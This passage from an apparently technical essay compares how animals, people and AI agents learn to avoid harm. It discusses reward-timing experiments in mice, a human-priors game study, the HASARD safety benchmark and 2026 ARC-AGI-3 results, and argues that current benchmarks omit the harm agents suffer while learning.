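The researchers tested simpler explanations for the faster learning. Mice that had only six pairings a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly, so fewer pairings per day can't explain it. Keeping those mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't speed up their learning much. Extra tones during the ten-minute gaps didn't slow learning, and unannounced drops of chocolate milk slowed it only slightly, so that it took 12 pairings.

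Most of this work used rewards, but the researchers also paired a cue with shocks. When they tripled the time between shocks, the animals needed a third as many pairings before they froze at the cue. This is a single comparison over a modest range, so it doesn't establish that an animal burned once a month would learn in one trial.

In standard RL, the learning rate doesn't depend on the gap between rewards. When Burke and colleagues fitted a temporal-difference model to their data, it needed more total training time as the gaps grew, unlike the mice. Their earlier model, ANCCR, fitted better. It learns at each reward by checking whether the cue came first, and each update covers the whole period since the last reward, so a longer gap means a larger update. When the researchers scaled a temporal-difference model's learning rate in the same way, it came close to the mice's behaviour but didn't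 reproduce the mice's dopamine responses.

A builder could use the rule without the rest of the model. For example, the robot's learning rate could be 0.01 for a burn one minute after the last, 0.1 after ten minutes, and 1 after 100 minutes or more. A burn after weeks of safe work would then change the robot's behaviour at once, but a rare accidental slip would too, which makes false avoidance more likely. In a comparison, the simplest precaution is to give every learner the same gaps between injuries and to test more than one gap.

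### What the learner already knew

Animals that learn from one encounter are helped by evolved tendencies, such as the chick's readiness to connect colour with taste. A language model that avoids a hot plate after one burn, or before any, may have been trained on text about thousands of kitchens. In both cases, the quick learning may depend on what earlier generations or earlier training provided. Tsividis and colleagues, whose EMPA agent learned most of its 90 games about as efficiently as people did, likewise attribute people's head start to evolution, development and culture.

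Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a game. They built a game in which the player had to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then redrew it in several versions without changing its structure or shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

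| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers looked like treats, and the key and door like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space was disguised, and no two platforms or ladders matched | 7.6 | 14.8 |
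| Decoy blocks hid the plain blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects were masked | 20 | 40 |

People took longer when dangers looked like treats than when plain blocks gave no clues, so misleading knowledge slowed them more than having none. Many people dropped out of the last version, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing. Some said they could finish only by memorising the game.

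These results are better evidence about exploration than about avoidance. Dividing deaths by minutes played gives between 1.7 and 2.6 deaths per minute in every version. The hardest version had twelve times as many deaths as the original, but people also played it eleven times as long. Dying only sent them back to the start, so they had little reason to be careful.

Dubey and colleagues also trained an RL agent on a smaller game with similar changes. It needed millions of actions, but hiding the meaning of objects made no significant difference because it started with no knowledge of ladders or monsters. It needed nearly twice as many actions when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which processes similar patches of an image in the same way. Even an untrained RL agent therefore starts with some built-in assumptions.

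Prior knowledge can also stop a learner from exploring. In another game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

A builder who only wants a working robot should give it as much prior knowledge as possible, but the robot's quick learning is then not evidence of a better learning method. Experimenters can partly correct for prior knowledge by using objects whose appearance does not show whether they are dangerous, and by adding a version in which the dangerous object looks harmless. If the earlier training caused real damage, the comparison should count that too, divided among the robots that use the training. For example, a thousand burns during development add 0.1 burns per robot if 10,000 robots use the training, and 100 per robot if only ten do.

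### What a damage signal seems to be worth

Earlier training also distorts the results of a common experiment, in which researchers remove one part of a trained agent and measure how much worse it does. Suppose a builder trains robots in a thousand kitchens where the hot object is usually a dark plate, and the robots learn to avoid dark plates. A second group trained without heat sensors would learn the same rule, so the sensors would seem almost useless. But for a robot that starts out knowing nothing about plates, the sensor might prevent two out of three burns.

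Maass calls this the schedule confound and expresses it as

$$\text{value found by removal} = (1-\chi) \times \text{value to an untrained individual}$$

Here χ is the share of the signal's benefit that the best fixed schedule could provide without the signal. If the heat sensor adds 100 points to an untrained robot's score and a rule about dark plates can provide 80 of those points without it, removing the sensor from trained robots lowers their score by only 20 points.

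In the simulation of floor layers, removing pain showed that it added 0.65 working years for trained workers, compared with 4.4 for a worker that started out ignorant. The formula doesn't predict the 0.65-year gain. A worker on the best fixed schedule lasted until age 61.6, longer than the worker that felt pain and remembered it, so χ is 1.40 and the formula predicts that pain would shorten trained workers' careers by 1.77 years. The formula assumes that trained workers without pain had found the best schedule, but they lasted only until 59.2.

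The general warning still holds, and Maass recommends reporting both values. A company deciding whether to add a heat sensor to robots it has already trained for similar kitchens needs the smaller value. The larger value is more relevant to a robot entering a kitchen unlike any it trained in.

### Benchmarks with hazards

Existing hazard benchmarks measure only part of what the fair test needs. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built six tasks in the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent sees through a character's eyes. The hazards include lava, long falls and poisonous items. The closest to the kitchen is Remedy Rush, in which the agent collects items that restore health and has to leave others alone. The researchers trained each agent for 500 million steps and repeated this five times. These are some of their results on the easiest and hardest levels, where cost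 measures contact with harmful items:

| Method | Easiest: reward | Easiest: cost | Hardest: reward | Hardest: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 50.8 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 68.3 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 28.2 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 36.4 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| PPO with a more finely controlled multiplier | 38.2 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 5.1 |

On the hardest level, subtracting the cost produced an agent that collected almost nothing. It had by far the lowest cost and was hard to distinguish from the baseline that touches nothing.

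The scores come from the last stage of training, so they leave out the harm the agents suffered while learning. Training lasted 500 million steps, or about 238,000 full episodes of 2,100 steps each. Maps of one agent's movements show that it first wandered at random, then collected rewards while suffering a lot of harm, then became too cautious, and finally settled on a safer route. OopsieBench, the set of household tasks, also scores only finished policies. This is reasonable for a robot that learns in a simulator, but for one that learns in a real kitchen, the omitted harm may be most of the total.

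Tomilin and colleagues also found that practicing on easier levels first helped. An agent that trained only on the hardest level of Remedy Rush for 300 million steps earned a reward of 6.7. An agent that trained for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn earned 18.8, with only slightly more cost. Both agents used the same learning method, but someone who saw only the final level would think the second had a better one.

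### Finding rules by acting

The nearest recent comparisons between people and AI models on the same unfamiliar tasks use puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, introduced a set of turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The designers avoided written language, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go", which removes some of the cues that Dubey and colleagues had to mask. For each level, the score is

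$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a capable human needed}}{\text{actions the AI needed}}\right)^2$$

with a cap for unusually fast solutions. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had essentially solved ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored up to 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some smaller models remain far behind, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

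Memory accounts for much of the difference in scores between test setups. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. At the same effort setting, it scored 98.6% with an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also relied on an adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A robot has a similar handicap if it works out why it was burned but loses that reasoning before the next round.

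The visual format may have mattered too. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level and people needed 47, although the medians were almost equal. It had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's private games, but those are also harder than the public games that the text games imitate.

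Prior knowledge still influences play, despite the designers' precautions. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played and compared their successful games with public records from AI agents. People correctly recognised 4% of the rules before they first took effect, and the AI agents recognised 7% to 11%. About a quarter of the human records and a fifth of the successful AI records contained analogies to things outside the game. One person thought an object was a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea. Liu and colleagues recommend future games whose rules contradict familiar expectations, similar to the version of the fair test where the dangerous object looks harmless.

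The AI agents also tended to recognise a rule sooner, on average 24 actions after it first took effect, compared with 91 for people. Some of that gap may come from the records, because people don't say everything they notice. Even so, the gap and the action counts together are good evidence that current models can learn how an unfamiliar world works from little experience, so a Q-learner that needs 16 burns is a poor guide to what they can do.

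A high ARC-AGI-3 score is much weaker evidence that models would avoid harm. The benchmark accounts for risk only through the number of actions, on the grounds that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. A lost life therefore lowers the score only if it leads to extra actions. Suppose a capable human needs 20 actions for a level in which the player has three lives. An AI that finishes in 20 actions after losing two lives scores 100%, while one that takes 25 actions and loses none scores 64%. Models also aren't told how ARC-AGI-3 will score them, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, so a reckless solution doesn't show that a model would be reckless when injuries matter.

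The games are easier than a kitchen in other ways. Their rules are deterministic, as ARC Prize acknowledges, so one bad outcome can show what an object will do under the same conditions. One outcome isn't enough to learn how a mug behaves if it scalds one time in ten. Some games also let the player undo a move, and none requires the player to remember a danger after a month of other work or to notice when an object is no longer dangerous. Researchers could adapt the format by recording every lost life, telling players that lives count, removing the undo button and adding objects that only occasionally do harm. They could then bring back the same objects weeks later, with some of the dangerous ones made safe.
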